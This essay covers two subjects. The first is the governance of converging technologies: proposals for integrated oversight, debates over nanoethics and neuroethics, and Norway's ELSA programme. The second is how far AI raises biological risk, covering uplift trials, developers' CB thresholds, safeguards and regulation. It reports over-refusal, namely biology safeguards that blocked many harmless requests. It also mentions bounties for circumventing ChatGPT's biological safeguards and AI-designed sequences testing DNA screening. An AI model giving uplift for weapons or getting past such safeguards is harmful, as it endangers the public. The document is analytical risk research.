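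Seth Baum, who directs a research institute on global catastrophes, argued for a single system to govern every emerging technology. At a risk conference in December 2012, he had heard speakers discuss synthetic biology and nanotechnology separately but make points that applied to both. In *Seven Reasons For Integrated Emerging Technologies Governance*, Baum (2013) concluded that one system could forecast developments for all technologies, deal with the political obstacles once and build lasting relationships with laboratories and companies. It could also share expertise on the misuse of civilian research and on risks that arise during research and development, and set common rules for monitoring laboratories and protecting whistleblowers.

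Baum's seven reasons all rest on the fact that different technologies raise similar problems, and none of them concerns interaction risks. A system built for those reasons would probably be more efficient and would bring together people who might notice a dangerous combination, but somebody would still have to assign them to look for one.

The bodies and proposals differ most in their legal powers and in how they would obtain information:

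| Body or proposal | Mandate | Staff | Legal power | Access to information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House committee | Coordinate policy on emerging technologies | Senior officials from about 20 agencies, who also had other jobs | None of its own | Whatever member agencies could share |
| OPCW working group | Advise on the convergence of chemistry and biology | About a dozen part-time experts | None | Published research, invited speakers and OPCW staff |
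| Davies's department | Product safety, pollution, workplaces and environmental monitoring | Roughly 40,000 from six agencies | Existing laws and a new one on products | Company data and government monitoring |
| Marchant and Wallach's committees | Coordinate the governance of one technology each | Small | None | Whatever others volunteer |
| Baum's single system | All emerging technologies | Not specified | Not specified | Common rules for monitoring laboratories |

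### One regulator or several

Joint oversight makes most sense where the same people face the same problem in several fields. A scientist who thinks a colleague's experiment is dangerous may be afraid to report it, whether the experiment involves a virus or a nanoparticle. One policy could protect whistleblowers in both fields. A university would also find it easier to explain its work to one office than to several with different forms and definitions.

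Scarce expertise is another good reason for a shared office. Davies warned that people who understand complex new products may be few and expensive. If three agencies each need advice on nanoparticles attached to viruses twice a year, none of them can justify hiring a specialist, but a shared office might be able to. Shared staff would also reduce the number of contacts that agencies need. Twenty agencies form 190 possible pairs, and few officials have time to keep up with 19 counterparts.

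Specialists are often the people who recognise an interaction. Doctors and FDA reviewers who knew how arteries heal, for example, were concerned about the blood clots linked to drug-coated stents. A general office for emerging technologies would have had to ask the same people. General knowledge of nanotechnology would not have helped much, and most of the relevant experience came from ordinary drugs and devices.

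Existing laws also set different standards. A medicine may be worth taking despite serious side effects, while a pesticide must not do unreasonable harm to people who get no benefit from it. Combining two agencies doesn't reconcile these standards, which is why Davies wanted new legislation. A broad standard for all technologies would be more flexible, but harder to enforce in court, than the specific test used to decide the Nanosilva case.

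Accountability is clearer when one regulator has a defined job. If a harmful medicine reaches patients, Congress knows to question the FDA. Nobody could sensibly hold a committee of 20 agencies responsible for a risk that all of them had overlooked. A single department would solve this problem in theory, but if the department were large, the responsibility might move to an obscure division within it.

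Mergers are also slow and expensive. When the US government combined all or part of 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security in 2003, Congress's auditors put the merger on their list of high-risk programmes, and some of the department's management was still on the list 20 years later. EPA itself came from a merger that Davies had helped to plan. Almost 40 years later, he wrote that the need for a more integrated approach to pollution had only increased, which is a strong reason to doubt that another merger would have been enough.

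Baum's political argument is less convincing than the arguments about expertise. Passing one law instead of ten would save effort, but it could also unite the opponents of all ten. He is also only partly right that the risks of emerging technologies, unlike those of climate change, come from the specific people who develop them. This is true of an accident with an engineered virus, but the danger from silver that washes out of millions of shirts depends on how many people buy the shirts.

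Merging agencies would also create new boundaries. The six agencies in Davies's plan did not include the FDA, so a nanoparticle designed to carry a drug into the brain would have remained outside the new department. No one in the department would have been mainly responsible for AI software either. The plan would have closed gaps between the regulation of chemicals, workplaces and consumer products, the gaps that mattered most for the nanomaterials of 2009, but would have done much less about deliberate misuse.

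The experience of the two official bodies supports a more modest arrangement, in which specialised regulators keep their powers and a small expert group studies particular combinations of technologies. The OPCW's group had a written question, members from the relevant fields and a time limit, and it found a weakness in the inspection rules. The White House committee achieved most when it gave three regulators a specific task. Its general principles covered every technology and left each agency working within its own statute.

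Such a group would need a right to information from companies and a rule that regulators must answer its findings by a deadline, both of which the OPCW's group lacked. It would also have to choose carefully which combinations to study, since even ten technologies form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

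## Whether attention split by technology

Critics often complained that governments and scholars studied converging technologies in isolation. They usually claimed both that nanotechnology, neuroscience and synthetic biology each had their own experts, journals and budgets, and that attention had moved from interactions between technologies to single hazards that scientists could measure, such as the toxicity of a particle.

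Governments can divide work by technology without narrowing the range of risks they study, and the reverse is also possible. Two separate offices might each study how their own technology combines with others, while a single office responsible for every emerging technology might fund only toxicity tests.

Claims of division and claims of narrowing also need different evidence. Separate journals and budgets would be some evidence of division, but it matters more whether people in one field used work from another. Narrowing is a change over time, so showing it takes figures from at least two dates, and shares of funding can mislead. If a government spends $1 million on interactions and raises its toxicity budget from $2 million to $6 million, interactions fall from a third of the total to a seventh, even though their funding has not changed.

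### The dispute over separate ethics fields

Neuroethics and nanoethics became separate fields within a few years of each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neuroethics* traces wide interest in the ethics of brain science to a 2002 meeting organised by the Dana Foundation, a brain research charity. The journal *NanoEthics* first appeared in 2007 and the journal *Neuroethics* in 2008. In the first volume of *Neuroethics*, Sheri Alpert asked whether keeping the two subjects apart risked "ethical myopia". A brain implant with a nanoscale coating, for example, belongs to both. A specialist in nanoethics might ask what the coating does to nearby tissue, while a specialist in neuroethics might ask who should be allowed to read the implant's signals.

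The best-known critics of separate ethics fields worked at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute in New York State. In *Response by Erik Parens & Josephine Johnston* (2008), two of them accepted that it was "not unreasonable" to speak of neuroethics or nanoethics. But they warned that people who did so might repeat work bioethicists had already done, and might exaggerate what the science could reveal about human beings. That September, in the *Science* article *Ethics: Do we need "synthetic bioethics"?* (2008), they and their colleague Jacob Moses urged ethicists, funders and policymakers to "resist balkanization".

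Parens, Johnston and Moses (2009) argued in *Ethical Issues in Synthetic Biology*, a report for the Woodrow Wilson Center's project on synthetic biology, that the questions raised by different technologies were often similar enough to share one ethical framework. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, they also thought the ethical questions were converging because the fields had begun to share tools and techniques. They grouped the questions by whether the harm was physical, such as pollution from nanomaterials or attacks with engineered viruses, or nonphysical, such as unfair access to new medicines.

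Public arguments about new technologies repeat themselves. Promoters call a technology revolutionary to attract money. Critics reply that nobody can know the effects of something so new, and the promoters then say that it is hardly new. Supporters of nanotechnology pointed out that soot and diesel exhaust had always contained tiny particles, much as supporters of genetic engineering compared it with ordinary breeding. Some people correctly predicted that the public would get used to test-tube babies, and others have since made the same prediction about brain implants.

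This similarity is a good reason to share ethical expertise, but it doesn't show whether the technologies interact. Nanotechnology and synthetic biology may both raise questions of fairness even if nobody ever combines them. Researchers can study those shared questions without asking whether a nanoparticle makes a particular virus easier to deliver. The Hastings Center researchers mainly showed that separate fields duplicated work. Like Baum's plan for integrated oversight, their proposal did not give anyone the job of looking for dangerous combinations.

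Adam Keiper, a writer on science policy, raised a different objection in *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* (The New Atlantis, 2007). He argued that nanoethics was premature. Doctors had practised medicine for thousands of years before bioethics emerged in the 1960s, whereas nanoethicists were discussing machines that might prove impossible. He also expected nanoethicists to talk mostly to one another. Even the editor of *NanoEthics* had written in the journal's first issue that it was "not clear that the issues will be new in any interesting sense".

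Supporters of specialised fields replied that some questions were new and took technical knowledge to answer. Roskies (2007), in *Neuroethics beyond genethics*, considered new questions the overriding reason for recognising neuroethics as a field. The neuroethicist Judy Illes called in a Tanner Lecture for a "true unity" of ethics and neuroscience, arguing that building bridges between them was no longer enough.

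One of Keiper's own anecdotes supports them. At a 2006 conference in Washington, a panelist worried about military research on nanosatellites, which are just small satellites and have almost nothing to do with nanotechnology. Someone who worked regularly with nanoscientists would have been less likely to make that mistake.

Norway's experience suggests how much effort it takes to gain expert knowledge of more than one field. Between 1991 and 2001, its research council ran a programme to train 25 people to doctoral level in ethics, and it reached that target. *From ethics of restriction to ethics of construction* (Nydal, Myhr and Myskja, 2015) reports that one of the programme's main aims was "double competence", a doctoral level of knowledge in both ethics and another professional field. Few people could acquire that much knowledge of four sciences, so specialists are hard to replace with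 generalists, though several specialists could work on the same question.

### What journals and budgets show

Journal titles are weak evidence of division. *NanoEthics* looks like a journal for a separate field, but its full title describes its subject as the ethics of "technologies that converge at the nano-scale", so it was founded partly to study convergence. Counts of publications in one field are also weak evidence. Illes cited a 2008 count as evidence that the professional community was taking up neuroethics, and *Neuroethics 1995–2012* is a later statistical study of the field's main themes. Such studies can show that neuroethics grew, but not whether neuroethicists read work on nanotechnology. Citations between the two fields would be a better test.

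Funding is stronger evidence, because grants determine what many scholars can study. Most early European programmes for ethical, legal and social research, known there as ELSA, were in genomics. Dolan and colleagues list British research centres that worked on genomics from 2002 to 2012 and a joint genomics programme that Austria, Finland and Germany started in 2009. The Dutch genomics initiative had a centre with about 50 projects on society and genomics, but the Dutch government set up a separate committee for a public debate on nanotechnology in 2009. In 2013, however, the European Commission made responsible research a theme across its whole funding programme.

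The amounts were small in every field. Norway's large genomics programme planned to spend 3 to 5 per cent of its money on ethical, legal and social research, but Nydal and colleagues report that it spent 2.7 per cent, or about NOK 43 million out of NOK 1.6 billion. Norway's nanotechnology programme spent less than 2 per cent on such research and 6 per cent, or NOK 48 million, on a wider category that also included health and safety and technical solutions to environmental problems. More than two-thirds of the spending in that category therefore went to other work, some of which developed products rather than measuring hazards.

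In the United States, the agencies' nanotechnology plans for 2006 gave almost equal shares of funding to social research and safety research. There is no sign here that toxicity had crowded out other topics, though one year's figures cannot show a trend. None of these budget categories separates out work on interactions between technologies. The figures therefore support the claim that funders divided their attention by technology, but do not show whether they turned away from interactions.

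### The move towards measurable hazards

Research on the toxicity of nanomaterials grew. In 2002 the chemist Vicki Colvin, who later testified to Congress, said her team had been "stunned" to find no toxicology studies devoted to synthetic nanomaterials, according to Keiper. By 2007, dozens of studies had begun. This growth filled a serious gap, but it does not mean that scientists had previously been studying interactions.

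Keiper also calls safety "low-hanging fruit" and explains why it became the first subject on which people agreed. Environmental groups feared damage to nature, consumer groups feared cancer, and companies feared that the public would reject their products, so all of them could support more testing. The debate became bitter when the ETC Group, a campaign organisation, called for a halt to the use of synthetic nanoparticles. It calmed after the insurer Swiss Re reported on the risks in 2004, and governments then began to pay for research and consider new rules.

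Some scientists and the British branch of Greenpeace noticed that once officials treated nanoparticles as a technical safety problem, they gave less attention to whether anyone needed the products. Ferrari (2010), in *Developments in the Debate on Nanoethics*, found that ethicists also commonly framed the issues as risks and benefits. This is evidence that the debate narrowed, but the questions that received less attention were mostly about purposes and values. People can ask such questions, for example whether socks need silver, without considering any other technology.

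Scholars continued to write about interactions between technologies. In 2007, Keiper sorted nanoethicists' concerns into four groups: safety, social justice, sweeping social change and the alteration of human nature. The last two included nanotechnology's possible contributions to AI, its use with genetic analysis to erode privacy, and the NBIC programme for enhancing people. Keiper thought much of this writing implausible.

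The best evidence that attention narrowed comes from official advice. The strongest example is from 2006, when the National Research Council set aside Congress's question about nanotechnology and AI and concentrated on measurable environmental, health and safety effects. But a report published the same year by another National Academies committee examined combinations of technologies that could lead to new biological weapons. It is therefore fair to say that American nanotechnology policy narrowed, but not that all official thinking about convergence did.

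### Norway's joint programme

If people neglected interactions mainly because attention was split by technology, a programme covering several technologies should have studied them more. Norway ran such a programme from 2008 to 2014, with a planned budget of NOK 63 million (about €8 million). Its research council had funded ethical and social research on biotechnology since 2002, and the programme extended this to nanotechnology and neurotechnology.

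In its 2008 plan, *Ethical, Legal and Social Aspects of Biotechnology, Nanotechnology and Neurotechnology*, the Research Council of Norway cited converging technologies and said the issues had much in common across the fields. It wanted researchers to learn by comparing technologies, and expected the programme to make it easier to fund projects that cut across them. Possible subjects included implants, synthetic biology, and military uses of biotechnology and nanotechnology.

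The programme's design also left out computing, the remaining NBIC field, although the plan mentioned surveillance by networks of hidden sensors. The council left risk research with no ethical, legal or social side, such as the environmental assessment of genetically modified organisms, to other programmes. Interaction risks often need both kinds of work, because an ethicist may notice that two technologies could be dangerous together, but somebody else has to estimate how dangerous.

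The early grants mostly followed the old boundaries between technologies. The programme first paid for four reviews of earlier research. According to Nydal and two colleagues, two were about nanotechnology, one about genetically modified organisms, and one about religion and human biotechnology. They add that neurotechnology was still largely a subject for the future, so in practice the new programme added nanotechnology to genomics. Nydal and both colleagues had received money from the council's programmes, and two of the three had served on programme boards, so they knew the history well but were not neutral observers.

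The council then invited "integrated projects", in which ethicists and social scientists worked closely with laboratory scientists. It spent about NOK 20 million on experiments with such projects in this programme and two technology programmes. A nanotechnology project with a philosopher working closely with its scientists would count as integrated even if it had nothing to do with biology or the brain.

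A small sample of later work looks similar. Minutes published by the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU, 2015) list six projects that researchers presented as posters at a conference on the programme. The projects included work on brain imaging, a disease-resistant potato, and the effects of patents on farming and fish farming. None of the six titles mentions a combination of the programme's technologies, though titles are weak evidence of what the researchers studied.

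Budgets for a single technology sometimes paid for work on several, so the questions researchers chose could matter more than the name of the programme that funded them. For example, Norway's nanotechnology programme funded a University of Bergen project on the ethics of nanotechnology, and the project's publications included a 2008 paper on governing converging technologies.

Norway closed its joint programme. Forsberg (2014), in *Institutionalising ELSA in the moment of breakdown?*, reports that from 2014 funding for ethical, legal and social research was to come mainly from separate programmes for biotechnology and nanotechnology, or from general programmes for the humanities and social sciences. The two technology programmes had annual budgets of about NOK 213 million and NOK 92 million and set aside 2 to 5 per cent for this research. That came to NOK 6–15 million a year, about as much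 as the joint programme had planned to spend, but the two programmes had already been funding such research before the joint programme closed.

Forsberg describes disputes within the joint programme over the balance between ethics and social studies of science, the balance between theory and fieldwork, and how closely researchers should work with scientists, but none over how to study two technologies together. A shared budget made such research possible, but the council would probably have had to ask for it explicitly to get much of it.

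### Other reasons for neglecting interactions

Legal mandates explain much of what regulators did. The FDA had to regulate a drug-coated stent as a whole, but no regulator had a similar duty to consider what nanotechnology might contribute to AI or to a weapon. Mandates cannot explain the National Research Council's choice in 2006, however, because Congress had written a question about AI into the law.

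A lack of test methods was a serious obstacle to assessing the risks of materials. In 2006, fourteen specialists in nanomaterial safety proposed a 15-year research agenda that included instruments to detect nanomaterials in air and water and better ways to judge their toxicity. Until scientists could measure what a particle did alone, they had little hope of measuring what it did in combination with an engineered virus, so it was reasonable to start with single materials. But some questions about interactions need no laboratory test, such as which agency would be responsible for a product that combined nanomaterials and engineered viruses.

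A reaction against hype fits the AI decision best. Many people first encountered convergence in promises of enhanced brains and machines that could build anything. Keiper called the dream of merging people with machines an "absurd fantasy", and Nordmann had criticised ethicists for treating remote possibilities as though they were coming. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) still thought it important to consider the ethics of nanotechnology, but warned against speculation. Their caution was sensible for each particular prediction, but plausible interactions often appeared in the same reports as far-fetched ones, so a committee worried about its reputation could avoid the whole subject.

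The history of DNA synthesis supports this explanation. The poliovirus experiment of 2002 did not surprise virologists, but after it officials could no longer dismiss the combination of sequence databases and made-to-order DNA as science fiction. It was easier to get officials' attention once somebody had shown that the technologies worked together, but by then the capability already existed.

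## How far AI has changed biological risk

The poliovirus experiment of 2002 showed that two technologies could be dangerous together, but it did not measure how much easier they had made the work. Researchers have tried to measure this for AI and biotechnology by comparing people who can use an AI model with people who can't. They use the term "uplift" for how much a tool improves a person's ability to carry out a task.

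### General models and biological design tools

General AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, learn mostly from text and code. They can explain a scientific paper, suggest why an experiment failed or write a program, so they mainly help people find and apply existing knowledge. Biological design tools learn from biological data, such as the sequences and shapes of proteins, and propose molecules or sequences that may not exist in nature. A general model can help a beginner immediately, but a design tool is of little use to someone who can't specify what they need or test what it proposes.

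Design tools have improved steadily. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a review for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes RFdiffusion3, a protein design tool that the University of Washington released in December 2025. The tool does the work of several earlier specialised models, runs about ten times faster than its predecessor and is free to download. But large models trained on biological data still struggle to predict the effects of mutations in viruses, and they do badly on cases unlike those in their training data.

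General models can now operate design tools by working as agents, which means they run other software and carry out a series of steps. A researcher describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agent writes the code, runs the design tool and corrects errors. Researchers therefore need much less programming skill to use design tools than they once did. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology, to approved organisations, with a plug-in that links an agent to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources.

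AI agents have also begun to direct physical experiments. GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments in Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratories, using earlier results to plan later experiments. But the experts Teran consulted thought that such laboratories could automate particular procedures, not the full range of a human researcher's work.

### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of uplift in a physical laboratory, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that represented parts of making a virus from a published sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77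 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced each sample.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent), which is not a significant difference. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent, though this fell just short of statistical significance. It also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When they pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range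 was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

The trial could reliably detect only a large effect on the core tasks. Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants based on expected success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. With so few successes, a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17 per cent. The result is therefore strong evidence against the expected jump to 40 per cent, but weak evidence against a doubling of the odds.

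The participants' experience suggests why AI helped so little. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to handle cells. The models often gave wrong answers on tasks that involved analysing DNA sequences, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less confident that the models were helping.

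Developers have since replaced all the models in the trial with stronger ones. Even GPT-5, the strongest OpenAI model in the trial, became available only about two weeks before the trial ended. However, participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a single project, so a real attempt would have been harder. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

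### Uplift on computer-based tasks

Studies limited to computer-based tasks have found much greater uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. The study had 57 novices, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such research. On some computer-based tasks, AI agents working without a human did better than the typical expert.

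Earlier results were lower. In the same comparison, neither a 2024 study of 15 teams nor an OpenAI study of 50 experts and 50 students found significant uplift. In 2025 Anthropic found no uplift in a laboratory study with eight people, but reported a 2.53-fold improvement with its Claude Opus 4 in another controlled trial. The studies used different tasks and measures, so their results do not establish a reliable trend, but they are consistent with AI having so far helped more with planning and analysis than with laboratory work.

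Novices may also be the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that someone with basic university training in biology could gain more from AI, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Hong's team found no effect of prior experience, but hardly any of their participants had much of it.

Before releasing its model Beam, the company Reflection tested whether it would help a novice plan a biological attack more than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial with 20 participants that found no statistically significant difference. The company concluded that neither model materially helped novices. The trial can't support that conclusion, because both models could have helped equally, and 20 participants are too few to rule out a substantial effect.

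Such comparisons are useful for deciding whether one more release would add to the danger, but they can miss a gradual rise. If five successive models each give 20 per cent more help than the one before, each developer would find only a 20 per cent increase, even though the fifth model gives about two and a half times as much help as the model before the first.

### What the developers' thresholds mean

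Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new weapon.

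Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that any model passes the CB-1 threshold, and applies the corresponding safeguards as a precaution. The CB-1 rating therefore means that the company cannot rule out that the model could seriously help a person with basic training, and does not measure how much the danger has grown.

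In June 2026 Anthropic called its CB-2 assessment of Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that the model, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Biology experts gave the next version, Mythos 5.1, a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved experts meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. None thought it matched a world-leading expert. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only a specialist was likely to catch. Opus 5.5 had several of the same weaknesses.

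Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic again decided that it had not crossed CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which people had 16 hours to write research plans using the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were. The graders' estimates are also weaker evidence than a comparison with people who worked without AI would be.

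OpenAI's High risk level covers models that could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", as quoted by the document tracker ConductAtlas. In the 2025 version of the company's framework, the next level, Critical, covered models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI's safety document *ChatGPT agent* (2025) treats the product as High, although the company had no definitive evidence that it met the definition. In April 2026, according to Teran, OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 in a tier equivalent to the one Anthropic gave its own model at the time, for models that are useful to people with some technical background but fall short of expert help with new weapons. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates the company's September model, GPT-6 Astra, Critical for cybersecurity and gives no biological rating.

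Outsiders have mostly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions but criticised its methods. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an online assessment of the Mythos 5.1 tests, accepts that the model probably fell short of CB-2. It criticises the decision for depending on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons, and for not having been checked by any outside body. It also estimates that human competitors in one design test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated the model's ability.

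Mowshowitz also agrees with the decision on Mythos 5.2, but wants Anthropic to say what score would have changed it. He doubts that the company's tests would reveal a sudden advance before it happened. The threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new weapons among the year's changes to its policy.

### The dispute over laboratory work

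People who expect the risk to grow quickly point to the pace of improvement and to automation. Teran reports a forecast that within two to five years, AI systems may design molecules, have automated laboratories test them, and learn continuously from the results. Gains could then compound, and the need for laboratory skill might disappear. Models' abilities in cybersecurity jumped in spring 2026, and Teran thinks a similar leap in biology is possible. On one biology benchmark, GPT-Rosalind already made its largest gains in a kind of laboratory planning that the models in the 2025 trial had often got wrong.

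Sceptics emphasise that someone with a good plan still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and has to test whether the product works. The trial supports them, as do the low feasibility scores for plans written with Mythos 5.2. Most participants in the trial failed with or without AI, even though the researchers had supplied the laboratory. Forecasters have also overestimated AI's effect here. Before the trial, a group of subject experts and practised forecasters expected 27 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure.

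An example with invented numbers shows how both sides could be partly right. Suppose 10 per cent of people get through a project's design stage and 5 per cent of those get through its laboratory stage, so that 0.5 per cent complete both. If AI raises these rates to 40 and 7 per cent, 2.8 per cent complete both. This is more than five times as many, but the laboratory stage still stops 93 per cent of the people who reach it. The outcome therefore depends most on whether automation removes that limit, which a study of computer tasks can't determine.

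Evidence from actual misuse is thin. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) describes a request for help with a grant application for research that might have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more dangerous. Such research can also lead to vaccines, and according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026), Anthropic could not tell whether the work in its cases was legitimate. The cases involved scientists, and we can learn little about scientists from studies of novices. Anthropic said that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it could no longer say this of its current models.

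On the available evidence, AI has clearly made biological planning and analysis easier, and has probably given novices modest help in the laboratory. Nobody has shown that it enables a novice to complete a dangerous project. But the models tested are more than a year old, and no trial of comparable size is known to have tested the models of late 2026.

### Defensive uses

The same tools help people prevent and treat disease. In 2022 South Korea approved a Covid-19 vaccine built on a protein nanoparticle that University of Washington researchers had designed by computer, before the current AI design tools existed. More recently, researchers used RFdiffusion to design proteins that attach to their targets about as tightly as antibody drugs do. FELIX, a US intelligence research programme, developed software to check biological samples for signs of genetic engineering, which could help investigators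 tell an engineered outbreak from a natural one.

General models may also spread defensive expertise. In an exercise with Mythos 5.1, five teams, each with a biologist and an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Only two of the biologists specialised in plant diseases. Anthropic reports that graders could not reliably tell those specialists' plans from the others, and that the best team without a plant disease specialist beat one of the teams with one on every measure. However, five teams is a very small sample, and nobody tested the plans on plants. A model that makes up for a missing specialist on a defensive project might also do so on a harmful one.

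Laboratory work slows defenders too. A vaccine designed in a day still has to go through animal studies, human trials and manufacturing. But defenders can work openly and have far more money and equipment than a lone attacker, so automation may help them more if governments and companies prepare to use it.

Safeguards can also hinder defenders. Researchers told Teran that restrictions on AI models often blocked useful work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August Anthropic began blocking about 85 per cent fewer biology requests, because too many of those blocked had been harmless, but kept its restrictions on subjects such as virology. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), biomedical organisations can apply to use Mythos, the same underlying model as Fable with fewer restrictions.

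### The three forms of interaction

The best-documented interaction between AI and biotechnology is that one makes the other more capable. AI agents let people without programming skills operate biological design tools, and better design tools let agents do more. A developer can test an agent with the tools available at release, but a tool that a university or company releases the following year may change what the agent can do, even if the agent itself stays the same.

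AI also weakens safeguards. AI-designed sequences have tested the screening of DNA orders. Another safeguard, though never a formal rule, was that few people had the expertise to develop a biological weapon, and those who did had usually trained for years among colleagues who might notice something wrong. The CB-2 threshold is meant to detect when AI could replace those experts. A determined group might then no longer need to recruit someone who could refuse to help or report the group.

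Like authority, the relevant information is divided among organizations. Suppose a customer uses one company's agent to run a university's free design tool, orders DNA from a supplier and books time in an automated laboratory. Each organization could reasonably judge its own part harmless. The AI company may have a record of the conversation, the supplier has the order and the laboratory has the experimental plan, while the university may not know that anyone used its tool.

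## Who is responsible for AI and biotechnology risks now

Different rules apply to AI companies, design tools, DNA suppliers, laboratories, and the health agencies that would have to detect and contain an outbreak. In the United States, many of these rules cover only people who receive federal research money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), the country has no overarching law on biosafety and biosecurity. The only enforceable legal penalties are in the rules on select agents, the listed pathogens and toxins that people need permission to keep.

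### The 2023 executive order

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that also dealt with DNA synthesis. Companies training very large AI models had to tell the government about their safety tests. The threshold for reporting was 10^26 computing operations for most models, but 10^23, a thousandth as many, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower threshold made sense because a biological design tool can be dangerous even if it is much smaller than a general model.

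The order also led to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, published in April 2024, which describes itself as a way to help "manage the risks of AI". It would require scientists with federal life sciences funding to buy DNA from suppliers that screened their orders, as the federal biosecurity board had recommended in 2006.

*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, a journal article, describes the two planned stages. From April 2025, suppliers would check sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the units of DNA, against lists of controlled pathogens and toxins. From October 2026, they would check sequences as short as 50 nucleotides, look for genes known to contribute to disease, including those from unlisted organisms, and try to detect short pieces that a customer could join together.

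Biden's order therefore put duties both on developers whose models might design a dangerous sequence and on the people who might turn it into DNA. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty for AI models. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) point out in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that this also left the standing of the DNA framework in doubt, because it rested on the same order.

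On 5 May 2025 Trump signed a separate order on biological research. It suspended federal funding for some experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous, and gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the DNA framework. The replacement came in November 2026, 15 months late. It is stricter about DNA than Biden's policy was, but does not bring back the reporting duty for AI models.

### AI models

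No federal law gives an agency broad authority over AI models. Developers set their own thresholds for adding biological safeguards and use mostly their own tests. OpenAI, for instance, offers up to $50,000 to anyone who finds a general way around ChatGPT's biological safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that governments require developers to test for catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency. Until a legislature acts on such proposals, each company can change its own policy.

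On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Outside auditors could make it harder for companies to ignore their own biological safeguards, but none of these deadlines is specific to biology.

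State law is stricter than federal law. Since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of a covered company's annual revenue. New York passed a similar law, due to take effect in January 2027. Both laws could face a legal challenge, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws.

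The European Union has the most demanding rules for general-purpose AI models. Under its AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". Its developer must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Companies can help show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which includes chemical and biological weapons among the risks to assess. These duties began in August 2025 and also apply to American companies that offer their models in the EU. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

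Britain has no equivalent law. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models for biological and other dangers, but depends on companies to give it access.

### Biological design tools

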